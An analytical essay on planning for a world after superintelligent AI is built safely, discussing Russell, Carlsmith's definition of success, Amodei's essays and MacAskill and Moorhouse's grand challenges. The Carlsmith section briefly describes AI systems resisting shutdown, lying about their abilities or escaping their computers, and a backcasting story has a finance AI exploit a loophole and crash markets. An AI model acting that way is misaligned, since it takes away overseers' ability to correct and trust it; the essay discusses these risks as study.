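# Planning for success with superintelligent AI: assuming it is built safely and working out what follows

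## What it means to assume success and reason forward

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has been asking fellow AI researchers "What if we succeed?" for about three decades. By success, he meant the field's oldest goal, a machine that can match or outdo people at thinking. Some writers now ask a narrower version of the question. They assume that someone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and that people keep control of it. They then work out what would happen next and what people should have ready by then.

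In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the question of what follows if AI succeeds to David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In one scene, a young literary theorist at a conference asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The critics are thrown because they had been fighting one another and had not thought about winning. Russell saw that one could ask the leading figures of AI much the same thing. He and Peter Norvig raised the question in print in 1995, in "What If We Do Succeed?", the last section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. By Russell's own account, the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

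It kept coming back. For a panel at a 2013 AI conference, Russell, in the slides *The Future of AI*, asked for the best case that AI could plausibly reach, the worst case, and what researchers should do now. Nine years later Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, still found that the AI literature seldom considered the question. Alan Turing had considered it, in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, and expected the machines to take control at some stage. Russell treats this as the natural answer: humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, so it is hard to see how they could keep power forever over something more intelligent. Russell's remedy is a different way of building AI, and in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024) it has hardened into a demand for systems with mathematical guarantees of benefit. (In the same talk Russell reports that Norvig thinks the field already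 has the basic template, as the Wright brothers had for the aeroplane. Russell disagrees.)

For Russell, then, the question leads directly to the problem of control. Writers who assume success suppose that someone has solved that problem, and they ask his question again.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI, though perhaps not far. Russell expects that any system with fully general abilities would already far exceed people in many areas, because computers have such advantages in speed and memory. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. The usual example of misalignment is King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted so literally that he could not eat.

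An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs once AI does most AI research. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Russell's slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*). It matters for planning past the moment of success mainly because it affects how much time people have to adapt. If the step from AGI to superintelligence takes decades, people can adapt as it happens, but if it takes a year, they will have to rely on whatever they have already prepared.

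### The steps of the method

Authors rarely set the procedure out, but it comes to something like this:

1. State the success assumption, the premise that someone builds superintelligence without humans losing control of it. A careful author also states what the premise leaves open, such as who builds the system and how many others have one.
2. Hold it fixed. If the reasoning runs into trouble later on, the author may not escape by imagining a kinder AI, or add drama by letting the AI rebel after all.
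3. Derive consequences for incomes, governments, wars, daily life or whatever else is at issue.
4. Find the consequences that go badly if nobody prepares for them.
5. Ask which preparations somebody has to make beforehand, because they would come too late or cost far more afterwards.

A calculation in Russell's 2022 essay covers most of this list. Russell assumes that general-purpose AI exists, works as intended, and only raises everyone on Earth to a living standard that is respectable by rich-country standards, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would then rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year. The extra $674 trillion a year, discounted at 5 percent in perpetuity, is worth 674 ÷ 0.05, or roughly $13.5 quadrillion today. The calculation doesn't depend on new inventions, only on AI applying existing technology more widely and more cheaply.

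Success would also bring problems. Companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology. Land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive, since AI cannot make more of them. Like most problems identified in the fourth step, these could arise even if no AI misbehaved. Russell stops there and turns to control. Someone following the method would continue to the fifth step and might notice, for instance, that a rule against hoarding is probably easier to pass before anyone has the technology.

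An author can use the success assumption without believing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that alignment looks difficult and that governments should prepare for a long halt in case it is. It adds that even if researchers solve alignment quickly, other problems of uncertain difficulty will remain, and world leaders will likely want years to understand and address them. For example, an aligned superintelligence may concentrate power in the hands of whoever develops it. Assuming success shows that the case for a halt does not rest entirely on pessimism about alignment, and that the preparation someone calls for can simply be more time.

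The third step is the most open to doubt. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, connects speculation about superintelligence with the old epistemological problem of whether anyone can know the ways of an omniscient being. According to the overview, opponents of such speculation would prefer an ethics for the smaller problems that actual AI systems cause. Their objection is strong against claims to know what a superintelligence would discover or advise. It is much weaker against claims such as "land will still be scarce" or "the owners of the machines will receive the income unless a law provides otherwise", because these rest on features of the world that the assumption of success doesn't change. Much of the reasoning about life after success is of this more modest kind, and it seems fair to trust it more.

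### How it differs from forecasting and backcasting

Unlike a forecaster, someone who assumes success does not estimate how likely it is. One person may put the chance of safe superintelligence at 10 percent and another at 90, and they can still agree about what would follow from it. The third step does consist of forecasts, but they are conditional on success. For example, if the owners of AI would receive most of the world's income, this step includes predicting whether they would share it.

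Backcasting runs the other way. It starts from a wanted future and reasons backward to the steps that would lead there. Five researchers did something close to this in 2022, when they posted six short success stories on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They wrote about transformative AI, a broad term for AI that changes society profoundly. In their stories:

- alignment turns out to be much easier than expected;
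- many technical and regulatory safeguards, none sufficient alone, work in combination;
- an accident frightens governments into strict regulation;
- the first powerful system happens to be aligned by luck, and its operators use it to align later ones;
- the United States and China agree to restrain development until international projects produce an aligned system;
- a government runs an Apollo-style project with a lead so large that it can afford to be careful.

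The researchers told the stories forward but used them to look backward for "catalysts" that would make each more likely. In the accident story, an AI system at a finance firm exploits a loophole and causes a stock market crash, and the recession that follows eliminates hundreds of millions of jobs. The public is furious, safety advocates get their regulations passed, and alignment researchers gain time and money. The catalysts include lobbying, publicity, auditing firms and "red teams", groups who attack a system to find its faults. The researchers thought several of their stories unlikely, but their purpose was to find ways to influence what happens.

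A backcast of this sort ends at about the point where forward reasoning from success begins, but different routes to success leave different starting points. The Apollo story leaves a single government far ahead of everyone else, while the story of combined safeguards leaves several international companies with powerful AI and regulators watching all of them. Both count as success, but a plan for sharing the gains or preventing a coup would look quite different in each. An author who assumes success and says nothing about the route therefore has to either describe the world it left behind or show that the conclusions hold for any route.

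### What counts as success

A reader of the six stories made a related complaint in the comments, that the story in which alignment is easy left out who would control the aligned systems. Bad actors might build the first ones, or well-intentioned people might build them and have no idea what to do next. The reader wanted a full success story to answer these questions. One of the researchers agreed that the criticism was fair and said they had left such problems out to keep the post short. Another commenter asked whether a single aligned system would amount to a stable good state. The reply compared the most realistic outcome to a more extreme version of the present situation with nuclear weapons, in which several powers hold the technology, most of them keep to some rules, and a small disturbance could still bring everything down.

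The exchange shows that the word "success" can leave a lot unspecified. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to define it in early 2025, in the first essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem. His definition starts from two goals.

The first, Safety, is to avoid a loss of control. Carlsmith has in mind AI systems that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about their abilities or escaping from the computers that hold them. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which this behaviour is so widespread, and people and better-behaved AIs have so thoroughly failed to correct it, that the power-seeking systems dominate the planet and humans are sidelined or dead.

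The second goal, Benefits, is access to the main good things superintelligence could do, including curing diseases and ending poverty. Carlsmith cares most about "transition benefits", meaning safe and very capable help with the arrival of advanced AI itself, such as designing the next generation of systems or improving coordination between governments.

In Carlsmith's terms, Safety without Benefits is a "costly non-failure" and Safety with Benefits is "victory". To have *solved* the alignment problem, people must reach victory by building superintelligent AI agents and becoming able to draw out the agents' main useful abilities safely. They could also reach victory by *avoiding* the problem, which means never building such agents and getting the benefits from narrower AI or enhanced human minds instead. Or they might merely *handle* it, by building the agents, using them only where that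 is safe (perhaps for mathematics research), and finding other ways to do the rest.

Two features of the definition matter a great deal when reasoning forward from it. First, Benefits requires only that some humans *could* realise the good things, so it is compatible with a totalitarian regime that has a superintelligence and uses it mainly in bad ways, or with a society that could cure cancer but does not. Second, a voluntary transfer of power to AI does not count as a loss of control. Safety still holds if people hand their companies, courts and armies to AI systems that have not manipulated or coerced them into it, though Carlsmith adds that the result can still be bad.

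Carlsmith also lists five more exacting standards and declines to require any of them.

| Standard | What it would require | Why Carlsmith does not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People could go on safely to the most powerful AI agents that are possible | The first superintelligent systems can help with later ones, or warn that they see no safe way to go further |
| Fully competitive safety | They could do so while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals | It is enough that safety costs little enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control |
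| Permanent safety | No loss of control ever happens afterwards | To seek this kind of finality is to try to control the future too much |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control happens in, say, the first few decades | It depends on what people do with an aligned system, and some ways of stabilising the world are frightening in themselves |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection | Limits on what an AI can do, and an AI that accepts correction, may be enough to get the main benefits |

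The near-term row is perhaps the most surprising, because one company could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while a rogue system is already loose elsewhere or a more reckless rival holds most of the power. Carlsmith acknowledges that a solution is very far from enough on its own. A solution provides safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

A weak definition of success is useful for planning because it leaves open problems to prepare for. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a narrow sense of the "control problem", how humans can stay in control of a superintelligent system, from a wider sense, how to make sure that the system turns out to be positive for humans. If an author assumes success in the wide sense, the outcome is good by definition, so the fourth step of the method yields nothing to prepare for. Assuming complete alignment has almost the same result,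 since an AI with the values people would hold after ideal reflection could presumably be left to act on its own. The question of who controls the system arises only under the narrower definitions.

Weak definitions of success also have a drawback. If success covers only the first superintelligent systems, people could still lose control of AI later. An author who uses Carlsmith's definition but writes about the next fifty years as if that risk were gone has assumed more than the definition provides. Much disagreement about life after success probably comes from people assuming different things, so it helps to check what each author has assumed.

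### What preparing is worth

How much effort should go into preparing for something that may never happen? A simple formula helps to organise the question. It is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the quantities in it:

value of preparing = *p* × (*G*₁ − *G*₀)

Here *p* is the probability that the success assumption comes true. Given success, *G*₁ is how good the future would be on average if people had prepared, and *G*₀ is how good it would be on average if they had not.

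Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of success, *p*, is 0.3. Outcomes are scored from 0, for a future no better than failure, to 1, for the best that success could bring. If a settled law on who may direct the first superintelligent system would raise the average outcome, given success, from 0.50 to 0.55, it would raise the expected outcome by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015.

For comparison, alignment research that raised *p* by one percentage point, in a world without the law, would be worth 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. On these numbers, the law is worth as much as raising *p* by three percentage points. For a pessimist who puts *p* at 0.03, the law is worth only 0.0015, less than a third as much as the research. The two are worth the same at *p* = 0.1. Pessimists about alignment therefore have some reason to neglect what comes after it, even if they accept all of the forward reasoning.

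The probability of success has to be estimated separately from this exercise, because a detailed and attractive story about life after success is not evidence that success will happen, although psychologists have found that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely.

The formula also assumes that preparation does not change *p*, which may be false. If the people who draft the law would otherwise have worked on alignment, and *p* falls from 0.30 to 0.29 as a result, the gain shrinks by more than a third, to (0.29 × 0.55) − (0.30 × 0.50) = 0.0095. But a law that settled who controls the system might make success more likely by calming a race between rivals.

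The difference between *G*₁ and *G*₀ is even harder to estimate, because it should count only the benefits of work that can't be left until after superintelligence arrives. If an aligned superintelligence could draft and enact the same law just as well a week after its arrival, *G*₁ equals *G*₀ and preparing has no value, however serious the problem. Some people think this is true of nearly every problem except alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agree that it is true of many problems but argue that many others can't wait.

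## Dario Amodei's account of what aligned AI could achieve in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad the effects of AI could be. His company talks mostly about the bad effects, but in October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes how the world might look five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right.

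Amodei usually says little about AI's benefits because he thinks market forces will bring many of them anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. He also worries that praise for AI from an AI company will sound like propaganda, and readers of the essay may want to keep that concern in mind.

### The kind of AI he assumes

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer, including running laboratory robots. Its owner can run millions of copies, each thinking and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single copy might be only somewhat better than the best people, but the copies together come close to what others call superintelligence.

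Amodei spends very little of the essay on the assumption that AI will be built safely. While listing what could slow progress, he remarks that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive, though he thought it could come as early as 2026. He also doesn't say who will control it, which hardly affects his reasoning about medicine but matters a great deal for his reasoning about politics.

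### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects both the view that such a country of geniuses would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little because society and the physical world set the pace. To find a position in between, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, the marginal return to hiring another pilot is zero. Amodei proposes asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

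He names five things that could run short or get in the way:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test. Smarter physicists might get a bigger accelerator built sooner, but otherwise they would be stuck too.
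- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

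Amodei expects all of these limits except physical law to bind tightly at first and loosen over time. For example, AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help improve the system of clinical trials. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than many people expect, because the same limits will still set the pace.

### From there to a century of biology in a decade

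The argument about biology is the most careful part of the essay. Amodei, who used to work in the field, starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He then argues that more intelligence would make these discoveries come at least ten times as fast:

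1. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searching.
2. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.
3. Many came from small, scrappy projects, so money was probably not the main limit.
4. Most do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

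Ten times the usual rate for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei expects a speedup of only ten times because each project still takes time, however many run at once. He is therefore very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. In symbols (which are not Amodei's), a project that needs *n* rounds of experiment, one after another, each lasting a time *t*, takes at least *n* × *t*. If a cure needs five rounds of eight months each, it takes 40 months however clever the researchers are, but a thousand cures pursued side by side could also take 40 months.

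If major discoveries drive only half of biology's progress, and the other half continues at its old speed, then making discoveries ten times faster speeds up the whole field only 5.5 times (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). The whole field speeds up tenfold only if everything else accelerates too. Amodei expects this because his AI would do nearly all of a biologist's work, not just analyse data, but it is a further assumption. He also mentions that promising ideas often waited years because other scientists wouldn't support them. He takes this as evidence that intelligence matters, but it looks at least as much like a constraint from humans, since a brilliant AI would also need someone to fund its experiments.

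### The predictions

The essay covers five areas, and Amodei's confidence drops noticeably from the first to the last.

| Area | What Amodei foresees within 5–10 years of powerful AI | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; 95% or more off cancer cases and deaths; prevention of Alzheimer's and most genetic disease; a lifespan of about 150 years | The argument about discoveries, plus historical trends |
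| Neuroscience and mind | Cures for most mental illness; better mood, focus and everyday experience for everyone | The same argument, carried over from biology |
| Economic development | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries; developing economies grow 20% a year | Past disease campaigns for the first; the second is a "dream scenario" |
| Peace and governance | Democracies lead the world, and freedom spreads | A strategy, with no claim that it will probably work |
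| Work and meaning | People find meaning without economically useful work; something new replaces the present economy | Everyday experience for the first; nothing definite for the second |

Even in health, some of Amodei's numbers go beyond what his reasoning supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take almost 150 years. He bases the 150-year lifespan on life expectancy having nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. He acknowledges that this gain came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing is a different problem, but he trusts the trend anyway. He also notes that people might double the lifespan within the decade and not yet know it, because nobody would have had time to live that long.

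Amodei's growth figures are aspirations. He imagines developing economies growing at 20 percent a year, with AI advisers helping them match the roughly 10 percent that several East Asian economies once achieved and new technology adding another 10 points. He writes that sub-Saharan Africa, with a GDP of about $2,000 per person, would then reach China's present level in five to ten years. At 20 percent a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would take the whole decade, and longer if the population grows. He also expects much of the rest of the developing world to overtake the present United States, at $75,000 per person, but only countries that start above $12,000 could do that within ten years.

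On politics, Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, since it can help either side in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI by securing the supply of chips and keeping them from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, until even its opponents would do better to join than to compete. This is the essay's clearest case of preparation that has to start before powerful AI exists.

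Amodei worries less about people losing a sense of meaning than about how they will earn an income, because he thinks most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. For a while, people could still earn money from whatever AI does badly or expensively, but eventually AI would become so capable and cheap that the present economic system would stop making sense. He thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, and that nobody has yet imagined the rest very well.

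### Fast theorems and slow drugs

Two years later, there is some evidence to compare with the framework. Amodei's reasoning implies that AI should speed up mathematics early and medicine later, because mathematics needs no cells, patients or particle accelerators.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how Claude, the company's AI, had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, but had made progress on a related problem. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude after six weeks of work, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean,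 a language in which a computer checks every step. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced "full confidence" in it the next day.

Claude could test its ideas on a computer, so the outside world hardly slowed it down, but understanding the result is taking longer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge published only the code, because the written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The Riemann Hypothesis also has no immediate practical uses, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

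One point of comparison is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. It identified the protein at the end of 2019. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that its fastest projects have gone from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that after this "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

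Rentosertib entered Phase 3, normally the last stage of trials before approval, on 9 September 2026, when doctors in Beijing gave the first patient a dose. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years if things go well. That is about as long as half of patients survive with the disease. The schedule that Proffitt gives, counted from that first dose, divides up roughly like this:

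- 26 months to enrol 320 patients;
- 12 months to treat the last of them;
- 1 month to get the first results;
- 3 months to apply for approval;
- 6 months for the regulator to decide.

Only the second item is time spent waiting for the body to respond. More than half of the four years is spent finding patients, which is at least partly a human constraint. More intelligence could shorten that search, perhaps through better organisation, and also by producing a better drug. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. As a rule of thumb, doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. With 80 patients instead of 320, enrolment at the same rate would take six or seven months, though regulators might still want more people to catch rare side effects. As an example of what is possible,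 Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which won approval in nine months.

It is too early to tell whether AI will produce drugs that work so well. In an earlier 71-patient trial of rentosertib, patients taking the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials at all. Those that have tend to do better than other drugs in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage may not last. A drug that Verge Genomics found with AI for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial.

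None of this refutes Amodei, since the AI of 2019 was far less capable than the "country of geniuses" he describes, and one drug's slow progress doesn't rule out many drugs advancing in parallel. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits his view about which fields would speed up first, but it doesn't confirm his prediction for biology because it provides little evidence of how much the limits slow progress in fields that have them.

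Rentosertib will have taken almost eleven years from the discovery of its target to approval if it is approved in September 2030, as hoped. If AI finds a new target at the end of 2026 and the drug moves at the same pace, patients will get it in the autumn of 2037, which is outside even a ten-year window that starts now. Eliminating the time spent on the AI stage would save at most a year and a half. Amodei's timetable allows about one year for the whole process, so it depends on much faster trials, and testing ten times as many discoveries would also require far more patients and hospitals. If he is right that markets will take care of discovery, improving the trial system beforehand is probably worth more than any effort to speed up discovery.

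### Richer and healthier, but otherwise the same?

Other AI company leaders have also described the benefits of advanced AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI in essays such as *Moore's Law for Everything*, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk in interviews. They mention cures for disease, better mental health, great wealth and excellent education. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill credits Amodei with the longest account but calls such lists "a far cry from a complete positive vision". MacAskill argues that advanced AI will change society itself, not just make people richer and healthier.

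This is a little unfair to an essay that spends two of its five parts on politics and work. But those are the parts with the fewest answers, and Amodei mostly treats each area as if the others were standing still. For example, he expects better health to rescue pension systems, because there will be many more people of working age for each retired person. Later he expects human work to lose its economic value eventually. If that happened soon, the extra people of working age would not be paying for anyone's pension, and the money would have to come from whoever owned the AI. (He does say that higher productivity could help too.)

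Amodei keeps the picture modest partly on purpose. He thinks the pace he describes is already close to the most society can absorb, and he leaves out topics such as copying minds into computers because they make readers take the whole subject less seriously. He would like a group of experts to write a better version.

### The same future with the dangers put back

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses the dangers of powerful AI at length. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents it as a sequel to his earlier essay and reports that he remains optimistic. Amodei defines powerful AI in the same words in both essays.

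The essay repeatedly uses something close to the method of assuming success. Amodei first asks whether the country of geniuses might turn on humanity. He then supposes that this problem is solved and asks what terrorists could do with obedient geniuses. Next he considers dictators and companies that might use AI to seize power, then the economy, and finally the side effects of progress itself. So most of the essay is about what can go wrong with AI that does what its users want.

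Amodei now worries about some things he was hopeful about in 2024. The first essay argues that comparative advantage will keep people employed for some time, because even someone who is worse at everything can still usefully do whatever they are least bad at. He now doubts that this would protect them for long. If AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even a tiny cost of dealing with that person could outweigh the gain. He predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he fears that owners of AI could grow rich enough to control governments. He also suggests that annual growth of 10 to 20 percent, which the first essay described as a dream for poorer countries, may be possible for the economy in general. He still wants democracies to lead, but adds that they must not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their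 own citizens.

Amodei lists rapid medical progress itself among the dangers. Trying to make people more intelligent, for instance, might also make them less stable or more power-seeking. He treats a century of progress in biology within a decade as almost pure gain in the first essay, but in the second he asks whether anyone could cope with changes arriving that fast.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found Amodei's remedies more worth reading than his warnings. The remedies include laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, a ban on selling advanced chips to China, better data on lost jobs, and higher taxes on the rich. Amodei sees the economic measures as ways to buy time. He has fewer proposals for the side effects of fast progress. He hopes people can use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent them, but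 says there is no guarantee this will work.

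## Which problems remain after alignment, and which can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research nonprofit Forethought, argues against the "all or nothing" view that only alignment is worth much effort today. Many people who expect superintelligence hold this view. They reason that if alignment fails, AI will take over and no other problem will matter, and that if it succeeds, people can ask the aligned superintelligence to solve whatever is left.

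They assume success only when they ask which of the remaining problems people could leave to a superintelligence. Their list of dangers still includes an AI takeover, which they discuss only briefly because other people have covered it. Their assumption of success is also weak. They assume that the AI is aligned, but allow that the people directing it might be would-be dictators and that officials might never consult it.

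### How a century could fit into a decade

Amodei reached his compressed century by counting discoveries in biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse cover technology in general, and they count researchers.

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The estimate for AI starts from trends as of early 2025. The computing power behind the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it go about three times further each year. As a result, a model of any given ability is estimated to become about ten times cheaper to run each year. The stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, cheaper models and more chips would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human rate.

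Such growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research. But once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which they call parity and think likely within two decades, it would soon do nearly all research.

To work out how much research a century of progress takes, they use a standard kind of growth model:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The division by *A*^2.4 reflects that progress gets harder as technology advances, because people find the easy ideas first. If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology's growth rate settles at 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, which is taken as the normal pace. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort has to jump immediately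 by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow 40 percent a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. After ten years, research effort is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620 times its level before the jump.

Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond that. In it, training runs have stopped growing, AI doesn't set off a spiral of self-improvement, and other gains slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, which makes about ten million-fold in the decade after parity and, in the model, around three centuries of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, and the conservative scenario still clears it a thousand times over. (One sentence in the paper puts the conservative figure at ten billion, but the table gives ten million, which agrees with 5^10.)

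The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this argument. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Phil Trammell with a less favourable model, in which AI first does the work that can be done in parallel and is left with experiments that must be run one after another. Progress therefore rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, about 13 times the original rate. This barely meets the threshold, and the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear".

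They also measure average progress, so mathematics and computer science could account for most of the century's progress while medicine advanced much less. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, do not share many of his views on this. But his argument about preparation still holds without the full tenfold speedup, provided technology outruns institutions by a wide margin. A speedup of three or four times might be enough for that.

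### Living through 1925 to 1935

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 had happened by 1935. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War takes about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. In late 1928 the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different course, "filled with far more risks".

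A tenfold speedup in technology is a problem because people would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed. If everything sped up equally, including people, history would come out the same. To illustrate the mismatch, the paper offers a second version, in which technology takes the full century to develop but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The second version is the better guide. Faster research would not necessarily shorten a naval standoff, because ships would still take as long to cross the Atlantic unless someone had built faster ones. A government in an accelerated decade might instead face several crises of ordinary length at once, each involving a weapon or political movement that did not exist when it took office.

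### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these developments grand challenges. A development qualifies if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. Expected value here uses the probabilities that an ideally rational observer would hold at the time.

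Suppose a new technology might let a totalitarian regime seize 1 percent of all resources forever, a loss equal to 1 percent of the scale. If good decisions cut the chance of this by ten percentage points, they are worth 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the scale, just enough to meet the definition of a grand challenge. The regime would not be an existential risk under Toby Ord's definition, because it does not threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The definition of a grand challenge also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades. Nobody can measure 0.1 percent of such a scale, so in practice the definition mostly shows how broad the category is meant to be.

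Takeover by misaligned AI qualifies, but the success assumption removes it. Most of the others remain.

Some of the problems that remain after alignment involve weapons. Better gene synthesis would make engineered diseases cheaper and easier to produce. A single large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal drone, the size of a large beetle, for every person on Earth. A much larger industrial base could also produce far more nuclear weapons.

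Other problems concern power. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and obedient AI could replace them. AI could also help a small group carry out a coup. The resulting regime might last, because it could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and restore it at any time. This would be an example of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or holders of power become very hard to change. Treaties could have a similar effect if AI enforced them forever, even after both sides regretted them.

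Competition is another problem. If caution slows growth, careless countries get ahead and the others feel pressure to copy them. Competition may also push people to hand one task after another to AI until they have little influence left, which is known as gradual disempowerment.

AI could also damage public reasoning, by making persuasive arguments for anything or by making people so suspicious that they ignore good advice. But it could also improve public reasoning. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. MacAskill and Moorhouse count missing such opportunities as a challenge, along with failing to share the new wealth. Their other challenges include the moral status of AI systems, the governance of space, and problems nobody has thought of yet.

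### A lead that grows by itself

One route to concentrated power requires no coup and no theft. In ordinary exponential growth, a country that is slightly ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. If growth itself accelerates, the ratio widens. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with economies whose size at time *t* is exp(*t*²). One group is a single unit of time further along the same curve, so its economy is exp((*t* + 1)²). The ratio between them is

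exp((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = exp(2*t* + 1)

| Time | Follower's economy | Leader's economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| *t* = 1 | 2.7 | 54.6 | about 20 |
| *t* = 2 | 54.6 | 8,103 | about 150 |

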